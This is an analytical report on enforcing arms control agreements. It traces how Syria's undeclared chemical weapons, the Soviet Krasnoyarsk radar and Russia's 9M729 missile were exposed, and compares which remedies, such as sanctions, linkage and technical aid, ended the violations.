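Assad's government collapsed on 8 December 2024. Israel then bombed sites in Syria, including known chemical weapons stockpiles. Israel's foreign minister said the aim was to keep the weapons away from "radicals" (Flatoff, 2026, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*). In February 2025 OPCW chief Arias met Syria's new leader, Ahmad al-Sharaa, in Damascus. The OPCW hoped to break the stalemate, according to *OPCW chief meets Syrian leader for chemical weapons talks* (2025).

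OPCW teams began visiting sites in March 2025. The OPCW had information suggesting that more than 100 locations, besides the 26 Syria had declared, might have been involved in the chemical weapons program. The new government was willing to help but knew little. Lennie Phillips, who once led the Fact-Finding Mission, told the Security Council that the government had "no institutional knowledge" of the program and that Assad's former officials were unlikely to give accurate information. Mines and unexploded bombs made many sites dangerous, and some sites were in ruins.

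The first results were fragmentary. In August 2025 inspectors sampled decaying buried barrels, and laboratories found a chemical warfare agent and one of its breakdown products. Further samples in January 2026 revealed a second agent. That month inspectors went to a site near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared cylinders that the Syrian authorities had reported, but the cylinders were gone. At a scrapyard they saw pieces that may have come from them, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. The government also handed over boxes of documents.

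Fighting in the region forced the inspectors to leave on 17 March 2026. They resumed work weeks later, and in May a team visited several high-priority locations in the coastal and central regions. It found dozens of undeclared aerial bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. The bombs were the type used at Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun, according to Arab News, and the rockets were the type fired at Ghouta.

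In June, Syria corrected the declaration it had inherited, adding a production facility, two storage facilities, empty munitions and a chemical used to make nerve agents. In August, OPCW inspectors checked the stored items against the new declaration and confirmed the destruction of 42 aerial bombs. Izumi Nakamitsu, who heads the UN's disarmament office, told the Security Council on 3 September that this was the first time since 2014 that the OPCW had verified the destruction of Syrian chemical munitions. The source for her briefing, the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026), is a machine-made transcript, but The Times of Israel's *Syria has started destroying Assad-era chemical weapon materials, UN envoy says* reported the same figures.

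In October Syria's foreign minister said that his government had handed over more than 100,000 documents and that 18 suspects, including senior officers, were in custody, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. In early November an OPCW team identified what it believes is equipment for producing or using chemical weapons, though the equipment's purpose still needs confirming. Sabrina Dallafior, who succeeded Arias, announced the discovery to OPCW members on 24 November, according to a report for Syria's state news agency by Ibrahim (2026), *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*.

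### What the finds prove about the old declaration

The 2026 finds show that Assad's declaration was false. It left out a production facility and dozens of munitions designed for chemical agents, which the government should have listed after an honest search of its own military sites. Arias said the finds confirmed the OPCW's assessment since 2014 that the former government had withheld information and tried to mislead inspectors. They also show that Russia was wrong to say that Syria had met its obligations.

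Inspectors visited the sites themselves, and a production facility, matching munitions and thousands of pages of records would be difficult to fake. The new government does have reasons to blame the old one, and its soldiers had controlled the sites for more than a year. Some of its leaders were once insurgents, and Assad had accused insurgents of carrying out the attacks. But Russia praised Syria's cooperation in September and has supported the OPCW's decision to restore Syria's rights, which would be odd if Russia thought the new government had planted the evidence.

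The finds prove less than governments have claimed. A British diplomat told the Security Council that they showed "unequivocally" that Assad's government had lied when it said it had no active program after 2014, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Analyzing 34 Sealed Boxes of Documents Handed Over from Syria*. The 42 destroyed bombs belonged to the treaty's third category of chemical weapons, which ThePrint describes as unfilled munitions and equipment for releasing chemicals. They prove that Syria hid something, but not that its factories were still working, because empty bombs could have sat in a depot since before 2013. The sarin used in 2017 is better evidence that some activity continued, and the newly declared production facility might show when and how, once inspectors have dated its last use.

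The matching bombs support the attribution of the Khan Shaykhun attack to the government, since they show that its depots held the same type. They can't identify the pilot or the officer who gave the order. They also don't show whether Assad decided in 2013 to hide part of the arsenal or a military unit kept it and told him later. The captured documents and the trials may provide evidence on this. For now, the case that Assad made the decision relies mainly on inference. The air force repeatedly carried out attacks that needed coordination and that Syrian diplomats then denied, and the government gave inspectors incomplete answers for over ten years.

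Nobody knows how much of Syria's chemical arsenal remains. In May the OPCW thought at least four of the locations it had visited might need to be declared, and it had not yet visited most of the more than 100 others. Israeli strikes may have destroyed some weapons along with the evidence that they existed. Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, told Arms Control Today that he doesn't expect a "100-percent accurate declaration". Iraq had the same difficulty accounting for weapons it had destroyed without witnesses.

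### Which remedies worked

The American threat of force in 2013 achieved more than anything else tried against Assad, though Russian pressure also mattered. Within about a year Syria joined the CWC and gave up some 1,300 tonnes of chemicals that it could otherwise have used. The threat worked partly because it was tied to a clear demand that Syria could meet quickly. It was much less useful for making Syria's declaration complete, because Washington had nothing visible to respond to if Syria kept something hidden. The Security Council's own threat soon lost its force. In February 2017, weeks before the attack on Khan Shaykhun, Russia and China vetoed sanctions over Syria's earlier chemical attacks.

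Technical help worked, but only on what Syria had declared. As the managerial approach recommends, foreign governments supplied money, transport and destruction plants that Syria lacked, and donors gave more than 48 million euros in 2013 and 2014. After 2024, Syria's government wanted to find what had not been declared but lacked the means, so help became the main remedy. Seven countries now work with Syria on destruction, and the OPCW has listed what its authorities need, including protective equipment and trained staff. Andrew Moore of the HALO Trust, a mine-clearing charity, told the Security Council that a two-year training project could enable Syria to clear explosives itself.

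Patient consultation did not get Assad's officials to tell the truth. Chayes and Chayes expected a deliberate cheat to run out of excuses and then either comply or openly defy the rules. Assad's government did neither for ten years, and Russia's protection in the Security Council made it easier to keep giving partial explanations. But the consultations left a detailed record of what was missing, which helped inspectors decide where to look when they got access.

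In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind the Ltamenah attacks, declare its remaining weapons and resolve the open issues. Syria did none of this. In April 2021 the conference of all OPCW members suspended its voting rights, the first such sanction against any member, according to Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). Syria also lost the right to stand for election to the Council. Yeni Şafak (2025) links the decision to the findings on Ltamenah and Saraqib. Assad's government still didn't complete any of the three steps. The suspension put little pressure on it, since it was already under heavy sanctions and fighting for survival.

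Air strikes did not expose the arsenal either. The United States struck a Syrian air base days after Khan Shaykhun, and struck again with Britain and France after Douma. The confirmed attacks between the two rounds of strikes used chlorine, not sarin. The first strike may have made sarin look too risky, or commanders may have found chlorine easier to get. Government forces also recaptured Douma and much other rebel territory in 2018, so they had less reason to use chemicals afterwards, regardless of the strikes. Neither round led Syria to correct its declaration. Israeli strikes after Assad's fall hindered the search. Syria's UN ambassador said that repeated Israeli attacks had halted some destruction work and forced the cancellation of visits.

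Nanar Hawach of the International Crisis Group concluded that "a decade of red lines, sanctions and strikes" never forced the weapons into the open, and that a change of government did. This is right about the hidden weapons, but it omits the much larger stockpile that Syria gave up in 2013. Hawach also said that the new government is cooperating to win sanctions relief and better relations with other countries. If so, penalties that Assad could ignore gave other countries leverage once Syria had leaders who wanted them lifted.

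When OPCW members suspended Syria's rights in 2021, they said it would regain them once it had completed all three steps. In November 2025 they empowered the Executive Council to restore the rights in light of "any progress made", adding that the decision set no precedent. According to DW, the progress that counted included the amended declaration and early work towards destruction. Syria had formally completed none of the three steps when the OPCW reported in May 2026, but the Council restored its rights by consensus on 9 July 2026, on a proposal from Qatar that 66 other members co-sponsored (Abdulghany 2026, *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*).

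The decision rewarded partial progress, which the United States had refused to do with Iraq. This time Washington joined the consensus, a day after announcing that it would take Syria off its list of state sponsors of terrorism. Members had far better reason to trust this government than Saddam's, because it was disclosing its predecessor's secrets. But they now have less to offer Syria in return for the rest of the work. At the OPCW's conference in late November, the Syrian delegation asked for a timetable for completing inspections and destruction, with the aim of ending the exceptional measures that still apply to Syria, according to Arab News' *Syria outlines efforts to tackle Assad chemical weapons legacy at OPCW meeting*.

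## A Soviet radar and a Russian missile: evidence from satellites and intelligence

OPCW members could vote to suspend Syria's rights, but the United States had no such body to turn to when it accused Moscow of breaking two bilateral treaties, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 and the INF Treaty of 1987. Neither treaty had an international inspectorate, Moscow could veto any Security Council resolution, and both countries had too many nuclear weapons for either to threaten an attack. Washington had to find the violations with its own satellites and intelligence services and then decide what it could withhold in return, which got the Soviet Union to tear down a radar but failed to make Russia give up a missile.

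### What the ABM Treaty allowed

The ABM Treaty banned nationwide defenses against long-range missiles but let each side defend two sites, which a 1974 protocol cut to one. American negotiators reasoned that neither side would strike first if both remained vulnerable to retaliation.

A government could build interceptor missiles in secret, store them and deploy them quickly. The large radars that would guide them took five to seven years to build and could not be hidden from satellites, so negotiators limited the radars too. Any new early-warning radar had to stand on the edge of the country and face outward, so that it could detect an attack but would be less useful for directing a defense of the interior. The Christian Science Monitor's 1985 commentary *Krasnoyarsk radar* pointed out that under these rules cheating would become apparent long before it mattered militarily.

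The treaty didn't limit large radars built for other purposes, such as tracking satellites. The United States had asked for the right to approve such radars, and then for advance notice of them, but got neither. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018), a study for a hawkish US policy institute, describes how Moscow used this gap for its cover story.

### Finding the radar and judging its purpose

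In July 1983 American analysts spotted a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Abalakovo Phased-Array Radar Facility, USSR* (1984), a secret report that the CIA later released, compared it with similar radars and estimated that work had begun two to two and a half years earlier. Koch and colleagues suggest that American intelligence had no reason to prioritize searching that region.

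The analysts could infer a good deal about the radar from photographs of the unfinished buildings. It stood about 760 kilometers from the nearest border and faced northeast across Siberia, where it filled a gap in Soviet early-warning coverage. Its antennas leaned at 20 degrees, like those of other early-warning radars, whereas an older Soviet type that tracked satellites had antennas at four different angles to follow objects across the whole sky.

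The United States raised concerns about the radar within months in the Standing Consultative Commission, the private forum the treaty had created for such disputes. Soviet delegates said the radar would track objects in space, but that didn't fit its design. They also said nobody could judge its legality until it was working. Waiting that long would have defeated the purpose of the rule, which was to give the other side years of warning.

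American agencies agreed that the radar violated the treaty but disagreed about what it was for. Defense Department officials thought the Soviets had chosen the site so the radar could direct a battle against incoming warheads. From 1985 the administration told Congress that the radar and other activities suggested that Moscow "may be preparing" a national defense. In June 1986 a secret CIA study concluded that the radar's main mission was early warning. According to *The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010), the study also explained that the builders had chosen the site to save money and be near transport, but the CIA didn't declassify it until 2000. The public therefore heard the accusation without the CIA's less alarming explanation. The released parts of the study don't address whether the radar could also have directed interceptors.

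In September 1987 the Soviet physicist Yevgeny Velikhov got permission to show the site to members of Congress, whose delegation took over 1,000 photographs and an hour of video. They concluded that the radar was meant for early warning and poorly suited to tracking satellites or directing a defense. They also thought it was not yet complete enough to be a violation. Koch and colleagues reject this view because the negotiators had wanted to catch such radars well before they worked.

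### What Soviet leaders knew

Soviet papers show that officials privately accepted the main American charge. In a December 1986 note published by the National Security Archive, Vitaly Katayev, a Communist Party specialist on arms control, wrote that the radar contradicted the treaty because its antenna faced inland.

Eleven months later the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, and five other senior officials signed a memo on how to bargain over the Krasnoyarsk radar, translated in the National Security Archive's *Considerations On issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*. They proposed to mothball the radar if the United States did the same with its radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in Britain, which Moscow considered illegal. Washington replied that it was lawfully modernizing older stations. As a last resort, Moscow would remove the Krasnoyarsk equipment if both countries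 agreed not to leave the ABM Treaty for ten years.

Former Soviet officials cited by Koch and colleagues said that the government originally planned a lawful site at Norilsk in the far north. Permafrost would have made construction there difficult and expensive, so the government chose Krasnoyarsk, knowing that this would break the treaty. It expected the United States to discover the radar quickly but to treat it as a technical violation. This explanation could be self-serving, but it fits the CIA's finding. It also means that better satellites wouldn't have deterred the violation, because Soviet leaders already expected discovery. They couldn't hide the radar, so they lied about its purpose.

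### Making new treaties wait

Linkage means making one agreement conditional on another. In March 1987 President Reagan said that compliance with past commitments was an "essential prerequisite" for new ones. But he signed the INF Treaty that December, while the radar was still standing.

After that he narrowed the condition to strategic weapons and space defenses. In a directive issued before the Moscow summit of May 1988, quoted in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, he said that the United States would sign no agreement on either while the radar remained. The State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 312*, his instructions for that summer's review of the ABM Treaty, said that even a complete halt to construction wouldn't be enough.

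Officials disagreed about whether to go further and declare a material breach, which would have given the United States legal grounds to end the treaty. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says* reported that the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the State Department were opposed, arguing that Moscow could build a national defense relatively quickly if the treaty ended, while the United States had no banned project it wanted to start. The civilian leaders of the Pentagon and the CIA replied that the Soviets could quickly put equipment into the empty buildings. Reagan reserved the right to declare a breach but never did.

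At the review in Geneva, the Soviet negotiator Viktor Karpov said that Moscow was prepared to tear down the radar in return for a joint statement. Edward Ifft, a State Department official on the American delegation, reported in a cable that the offer applied to the radar "or its equipment, whatever that means" (Ifft 1988, *Telegram From the Delegation to the Nuclear and Space Talks in Geneva*). The review ended without agreement. An ambassador quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post* thought the dispute had become a matter of "face", with Washington determined to extract a confession that Moscow was determined not to give.

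In a letter of September 1989, Gorbachev promised President George H. W. Bush that he would dismantle the radar, this time without conditions. A month later Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the station, "as big as an Egyptian pyramid", had openly violated the treaty. He also claimed that the leadership had taken some time to learn the truth, although he had signed the 1987 memo. Demolition began in spring 1990, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990).

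Shevardnadze's speech is the best evidence that linkage mattered. *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (Los Angeles Times, 1989) reported him saying that the radar had made Washington wary of further agreements and that removing it opened the way to a treaty on strategic arms. He was defending an unpopular decision against complaints that seem to have come from the military, so he had a reason to stress the benefits. Koch and colleagues give more credit to steady pressure at the highest levels and to Gorbachev's wish for better relations with the West, and they think the meetings of the treaty's commission had no discernible effect. But Washington had found something that Moscow wanted, and it kept making the same demand for six years. Once Moscow had admitted the violation, Bush became more flexible. A 1990 directive allowed him to complete the strategic arms treaty, START, if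 the demolition was making reasonable progress, and he signed it in 1991.

### What the INF Treaty banned

The INF Treaty banned all ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. It allowed missiles of the same range on ships and aircraft. Inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty specified, and after that each country relied on its own intelligence.

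The main American account of the violation is Ford (2020), *Russian Arms Control Compliance*. Christopher Ford was then an assistant secretary of state in the administration that had left the treaty, so he had reason to justify that decision. He writes that Russia was openly seeking to end or change the treaty by 2004, and probably began secretly developing the 9M729, a ground-launched cruise missile, by the mid-2000s. Flight tests began in 2008.

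The annual US compliance reports from 2010 to 2013 said that no INF issues had been raised. American officials first raised the missile with Russia in May 2013, at least five years after the first test, and the US publicly accused Russia of a violation in its 2014 report. Ford doesn't say whether intelligence agencies missed the early tests, needed more evidence to interpret them, or told policymakers who chose to wait.

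### Denials, counter-accusations and withdrawal

At first Russia said it didn't know which missile the Americans meant. After Washington published the Russian designation in late 2017, Moscow acknowledged that the 9M729 existed but said it couldn't fly 500 kilometers. In January 2019 Russian officers showed journalists and foreign military attachés a launch canister and said the missile's maximum range was 480 kilometers. The display did little to prove this, because observers can't determine a missile's range by looking at its canister.

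Russia also accused the United States of three violations, saying that armed drones met the treaty's definition of cruise missiles, that target missiles used in defense tests were banned weapons, and that launchers at an American missile defense base in Romania could fire cruise missiles. Washington rejected all three charges. The third became harder to dismiss in August 2019, when the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile from the same family of launcher. The test was legal because the treaty had ended sixteen days earlier, and American officials said the Romanian launchers lacked the equipment to fire such missiles. Inspectors might have been able to check this in Romania, but the inspection system had already expired.

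The treaty's forum, the Special Verification Commission, met in November 2016 and December 2017 without resolving either side's complaints. Consultation couldn't settle the dispute over the missile's range because Russia knew the range and the United States could demonstrate it only with secret data.

The United States declared Russia in material breach in 2018. It suspended its obligations in February 2019 and said it would leave in six months if Russia didn't return to compliance. Russia suspended its obligations too, and the treaty ended on 2 August. By then, according to Ford, Russia had deployed several battalions of the missile.

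### Why the evidence stayed secret

Publishing the best American evidence about the 9M729 missile could have shown Russia how the United States watched its missile tests. A government that learns which launches its rival tracked, and how accurately, can work out where the rival's sensors are weak. Intercepted signals are even more sensitive, because the other side may change how it transmits them. But a government that withholds such evidence has to ask the public to take its word.

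In November 2018 Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, said that Russia had tested the missile from a fixed launcher at well over 500 kilometers and from a mobile launcher at shorter distances. The treaty allowed fixed-launcher tests of missiles meant for ships or aircraft, so either kind of test might have looked lawful on its own. Coats said that Russia had used the two together to develop a banned weapon. He didn't publish the tracking data, so outsiders could assess his reasoning but couldn't check the measurements behind it.

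The United States could show its allies more evidence in private, and in December 2018 NATO's foreign ministers endorsed its finding. Private sharing helps persuade governments that already trust the source, but it does much less to persuade others. They had reason to be doubtful, because American claims about Iraq's weapons had turned out to be wrong only fifteen years before.

Politicians have further reasons to hesitate. In an article kept in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Soviet Arms Control Compliance and US Policy* (1983), Senator Malcolm Wallop built on Iklé's essay about what follows detection. He argued that politicians in a democracy doubt their evidence will convince the public unless the violator confesses, and that those who championed a treaty fear looking foolish if it fails. Wallop opposed arms control as then practiced, but the 9M729 dispute fits his description.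 Russia never confessed, so critics could always ask for more proof.

More evidence about the missile appeared after the treaty ended. In October 2025 Ukrainian officials said that Russia had been firing 9M729s at their country and that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometers, far beyond the 480-kilometer range that Russia declared in 2019. The claim comes from a country at war with Russia, and a missile fired in 2025 might differ from the earlier version, but debris and flight paths are evidence that Washington didn't have to declassify.

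### Why pressure worked on the radar and not the missile

The radar was large, fixed and illegal because of where it stood, so anyone with a map and a photograph could check the main facts. The 9M729 was illegal because of how far it could fly from a ground launcher, which an outsider couldn't see. The United States also discovered the radar years before it could have worked, so Moscow had only an unfinished building to lose, but Russia had been testing the missile for six years when the United States publicly accused it in 2014.

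The Soviet Union and Russia also wanted different things. Soviet leaders wanted a strategic arms treaty, and they wanted to keep the ABM Treaty because it restrained American missile defenses, so Washington had something to withhold. Russia had already shown that it disliked the INF Treaty, partly because the treaty didn't bind neighbors such as China that were building similar missiles. A threat to leave it therefore put little pressure on Moscow. American withdrawal freed Russia from the limit and made the United States the country that formally ended the treaty. Washington also had its own reason to leave, to counter China's missiles, which made its offer to stay less persuasive.

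The United States made little use of the strategic treaties as leverage over the 9M729 missile. It signed New START, which limited long-range nuclear weapons, in 2010, before it had raised the missile with Russia. Ford reports that Russia complied with that treaty through 2020, while violating the INF Treaty. If the United States had ended New START over the missile, it would have lost inspections and limits that it valued. The radar case had involved agreements that weren't yet signed, and a government loses less by delaying a new treaty than by abandoning one that is working.

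### After New START

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each. On-site inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. In January 2023 the United States found Russia in non-compliance for refusing to allow inspections. The next month President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, blaming American support for Ukraine, but Russia said it would stay within the numerical limits. Russia was now using linkage itself, withholding cooperation on arms control because of a war. It did this openly, so the breach wasn't secret.

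New START expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor ready. In September 2025 Putin had offered to observe its limits for another year if the United States did the same, but that promise would not have been legally binding or backed by inspections. Russia had also announced in August 2025 that it no longer considered itself bound by its self-imposed moratorium on deploying intermediate-range missiles. With New START and the INF Treaty both gone, either country can build up these forces without violating an agreement. Each can still count the other's missile silos and submarines by satellite, but neither has the New START inspections that could check how many warheads a missile carried.

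## Comparing the cases: what exposed the cheating and what ended it

American pressure helped to remove a Soviet radar but had no effect on a Russian missile, so no single case can show which remedies work against a government that cheats on purpose. Researchers have compared violations to learn more, but they have few cases to study, and some researchers work for governments or institutes that have a position to defend.

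### Studies that compare violations

Koch and colleagues made the most systematic comparison. They asked the same twelve questions about four cases: Germany's evasion of the Versailles Treaty's disarmament clauses between 1919 and 1935, the Krasnoyarsk radar, Iraq, and North Korea. The questions included what the violator hoped to gain, whether it had accepted the agreement freely, how easily it could hide the banned weapons, and which responses other states tried. The US Defense Threat Reduction Agency funded the study, and the National Institute for Public Policy, which published it, generally takes a hawkish view of arms control.

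The prospect of detection or punishment did not prevent the violation in any of the four cases. Efforts short of war restored compliance only in the radar case. Koch and colleagues mainly blame unequal stakes, since Germany, Iraq and North Korea cared more about their weapons than other states cared about enforcing the rules. They also conclude that authoritarian governments cheat more than democracies, that states are more likely to break agreements forced on them, and that bilateral agreements are easier to enforce than multilateral ones. They think the threat of military action may be the most effective way to induce compliance when a violator is authoritarian or accepted the terms under duress.

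Four cases can't support all of this. Germany was a democracy for most of the period studied, and its army evaded the limits with the help or tolerance of elected politicians. Showing that authoritarian governments cheat more often would also require counting the authoritarian governments that complied. The claim about bilateral agreements rests on the radar alone, and the INF Treaty was bilateral too. Unequal stakes are a plausible explanation, but a government's determination is hard to measure except by whether it gave in, which is what needs explaining.

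Koch and colleagues anticipate the objection that they studied only violations, and reply that arms control agreements nobody ever violated are rare. But an agreement with almost 200 members counts as violated if one member cheats, so a large share of agreements could be violated even if very few governments cheat.

The political scientist Etel Solingen explains the pattern differently. In the POSSE interview *Sanctions, Statecraft, and Nuclear Proliferation*, she attributes most breaches of nuclear commitments to regimes whose survival depends on an inward-looking economy, and names Libya, Iran, Syria and Iraq. This would explain why some dictatorships keep their promises and why sanctions often achieve less than hoped. Leaders who don't rely on foreign trade lose less when others cut it off.

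Researchers have also studied why states punish some violators and not others. Alongside the managerial approach, scholars have proposed a "punitivist" model of treaty design, which relies on penalties for a breach. But the penalties in a treaty's text seem to matter less than the scale of the breach and the identity of the violator. Small breaches tend to lead to consultation, whatever the text allows. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched about a fifth of a gram of uranium, and the IAEA's Board never reported the case to the Security Council. When the United States and Russia missed the final deadline of April 2012 for destroying their chemical weapons, the treaty's other members asked for more reporting and set no penalty. Large breaches, such as Iraq's, have brought the responses the treaties prescribe, unless the violator was a permanent member of the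 Security Council or a close ally of one.

The six cases mostly fit this account. No treaty body ever punished Moscow. Syria lost its vote in the OPCW, where Russia has no veto, but escaped new Security Council sanctions. The radar case qualifies this account, because the Soviet Union was safe from formal punishment but still gave way when Washington withheld something it wanted. Favoritism may not explain every lenient response. Governments may have let South Korea off because its other commitments suggested that it shared the NPT's aims, so that punishing it would have achieved little.

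### Counting violations

The US government's annual compliance reports, which began in 1984, come closest to a running count of violations. According to Ford, the 1985 edition claimed nine cases of Soviet violations. His own review of Russia's record since the Cold War covers nine subjects. He finds consistent compliance on one, strategic nuclear arms, ambiguity on two, and problems on six, which range from the INF Treaty to nuclear testing.

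These numbers are a poor measure of deliberate secret cheating, partly because they include open conduct. Russia announced in 2007 that it was suspending a treaty on conventional forces in Europe, and its limits on observation flights under the Open Skies Treaty were obvious to the crews. The early reports also counted breaches of political promises along with breaches of law. A single heading can cover either a late notification of a military exercise or a secret weapons program that employed tens of thousands of people.

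The findings also change in ways that outsiders can't check. The 2005 report judged that Russia still had an offensive biological weapons program. The 2010 report found no indications that Russian biological research served a banned purpose, though it couldn't say whether Russia had disposed of what it inherited. By 2025 the State Department was again asserting that a program existed. Russia's activities, the American evidence, or the standard of proof may have changed.

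The reports may also be politically biased, since the government that writes them is a party to many of the treaties they cover. The Federation of American Scientists argued that the Trump administration saw the 2020 edition as a tool "to provide justification for shedding treaties". Ford, who praised the reports, was serving in that administration. The bias need not always favour accusation, since the 1985 report said Washington was keeping some compliance issues out of the public version.

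Ford concludes from the reports that Moscow cheated more when it saw the United States as an adversary and less when relations improved. The biological program is an exception, because it continued even when relations were friendliest, as Gorbachev and then Yeltsin sought Western help.

Newer datasets cover many more agreements but leave out violations. The Alva Myrdal Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements* describes a database from Uppsala University in Sweden that covers arms control agreements since 1817. The centre released it in June 2024 and expanded it a year later. It has separate files on the agreements, the weapons and facilities they cover, the ways of checking compliance, and the links between agreements. The published charts in the centre's *AMC Data* track membership, commitments and withdrawals, but not violations.

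*Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026), the product of a two-day research sprint, records who does the checking in 99 verification mechanisms across 31 agreements. In bilateral agreements, the parties inspect each other in 58 of 61 mechanisms. International bodies run 21 percent of all mechanisms but 9 of the 13 challenge inspections, which are prompted by a suspected violation. These figures describe what the agreements provide for, not how often anyone used the provisions or what they found. To test whether stronger checks go with less cheating, a researcher would have to add a record of suspected, confirmed and disproved violations to the database.

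### The six cases side by side

The dates in this table depend on which event one counts as the start. For example, North Korea made its false declaration in 1992, but the plutonium it concealed may date from 1989.

| Case | From breach to exposure | What exposed it | Remedies tried | What ended it | Could others verify the end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | 14 years to the first senior defector (1975–1989); 17 to a public admission | Defectors, then an admission and archives | Private protests, visits, conversion aid; later, sanctions | Soviet collapse and foreign aid ended the civilian part; the military part is disputed | Civilian sites only |
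| Iraq | About 10 years for the nuclear program; 4 for the biological program hidden in 1991 | Inspectors with wide powers; a defector added details | Embargo, inspections, threats, air strikes, invasion | Defeat, embargo and fear of attack, years before the invasion | Only by searching an occupied country, and not completely |
| North Korea | Months for the false plutonium declaration; unknown for enrichment | Samples and satellite photographs; intelligence on enrichment | Consultation, a special inspection request, incentives, sanctions | Nothing; a freeze stopped plutonium production for 8 years | The freeze only |
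| Syria | About 12 years to physical proof (2013–2026) | Evidence from attacks, then access under a new government | Threat of force, consultation, technical help, suspension, sanctions, air strikes | The threat of force removed the declared stockpile; the fall of the government opened the rest | In part; the search continues |
| Krasnoyarsk radar | About 2 years | Satellites | Consultation, linkage, pressure from presidents | Demolition from 1990, after linkage and Gorbachev's change of policy | Yes |
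| 9M729 missile | 5 years to a private accusation; 6 to a public one (2008–2014) | US intelligence | Consultation, pressure from allies, threat of withdrawal | Nothing; the treaty ended in 2019 | No |

Other states found violations fastest when the banned object was too big to hide or when inspectors could measure the material. The Soviet biological program took longest to expose because it was physically small, looked civilian and faced no inspectors. Exposure here means good evidence of a violation, and suspicion usually came earlier. Washington suspected the Soviet laboratories a decade before a senior scientist defected, and the OPCW began to doubt Syria's declaration in 2014.

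Routine checks of declared sites provided the main evidence of cheating only in North Korea, where the samples came from a declared plant. In the other cases, the decisive evidence came from outside the ordinary inspection system, through satellites, defectors, inspectors with exceptional powers, or a new government that let inspectors in.

### What each remedy achieved

In all six cases other states or inspectors asked for clarification, but no government stopped a banned activity just because someone asked about it. The questions did force each government to give an explanation that others could test, such as the claim that the radar was for tracking objects in space. They also helped to clear a suspect. American officials suspected for years that Soviet nuclear tests had exceeded the limit in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. Ford reports that joint measurements of explosions by the two countries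 showed that they had not. *Compliance and Enforcement* (Revill, Borrie and colleagues, 2019), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, stresses agreed procedures for resolving such concerns. These procedures are valuable for this reason, even though a determined cheat can use them to gain time.

Technical help destroyed most of the chemicals Syria had declared and moved Soviet civilian laboratories to legitimate work, but it never reached what a government was still hiding. Russia's military laboratories refused help, and Assad accepted it for his declared chemicals while keeping undeclared bombs.

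Transparency made some cheating harder and moved some of it elsewhere. Inspectors in Iraq forced admissions that its leaders had planned to avoid. In North Korea, cameras monitored the plutonium plants while the government worked on enrichment in places without cameras. Inspections can also end too soon. Koch and colleagues blame the INF Treaty's limited inspection period on the belief that ten years of checks after the last missile's destruction would be enough, and they advise governments never to weaken verification in response to improved relations. A government may also have reason to keep evidence of a violation secret, because other members who see proof of cheating and no response may doubt that the treaty is worth keeping.

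Positive incentives had a real but narrow success in North Korea, where the promise of reactors and fuel oil helped to freeze plutonium production. After the 2006 nuclear test, Koch and colleagues note, Washington offered further concessions, including removal from its list of state sponsors of terrorism, and got no lasting compliance. According to Davenport's (2025) review, *Sanctions for Nuclear Disarmament and Non-Proliferation* credits a mix of rewards and penalties with helping to bring West Germany into the NPT in 1969, but West Germany was deciding whether to join and had no secret program to give up. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is a closer comparison. It produced limits that inspectors could verify, but lifting sanctions didn't bring Iran the economic benefits it expected, and the United States left the deal in 2018 although Iran was complying. A government offered a reward for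 stopping therefore has to consider whether the next administration will honor the offer.

Suspending membership rights has been a weak penalty. North Korea responded to a small cut in IAEA aid by quitting the agency, and Assad ignored the loss of Syria's OPCW vote. His successors wanted the vote back, so the suspension gave the OPCW something to offer them.

Studies of sanctions find low success rates. Bekaj (2025), in *Sanctions alone may not stop nuclear proliferation*, estimates that sanctions alone work about 20 to 30 percent of the time, and counts Libya and South Africa as the successes. Two successes give that rate only if he counted seven to ten countries, but he names five when he makes the claim. South Africa built its bombs before it joined the NPT, so only Libya gave up a secret violation. Libya announced its decision in December 2003, after secret talks with the United States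 and Britain. The United States and its allies had invaded Iraq a few months earlier, and a shipment of centrifuge parts had recently been seized, so sanctions alone probably don't explain Libya's decision.

In the book that Davenport reviews, George Lopez writes that sanctions are most likely to change a government's behavior in their first two and a half years. Iraq fits this only partly, since it destroyed most of its weapons within a year of the embargo but kept its biological program for five years. Another contributor, Rishika Chauhan, distinguishes four purposes of sanctions: to show a response, deter, constrain and coerce. Judged by these purposes, the embargo on Iraq did better than it seemed to, because it helped to prevent rearmament even when it no longer produced honest declarations. Sanctions on North Korea have achieved neither result, and Koch and colleagues partly blame China,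 which feared that strict enforcement would bring down the government.

Linkage produced the best single result, the demolition of the Soviet radar. The United States had refused to complete a strategic arms treaty until Gorbachev dealt with the radar, and he had it demolished. In 1990 and 1991 it protested to him in private about the biological weapons program but set no such condition, and it signed the strategic treaty while he was still denying that the program existed. This is the closest the record comes to a controlled comparison, but the two violations also differed in other ways. The radar was public, unfinished and of limited military use, while exposing the laboratories would have set Gorbachev against his own military. Koch and colleagues give more credit to constant pressure at the highest level than to linkage.

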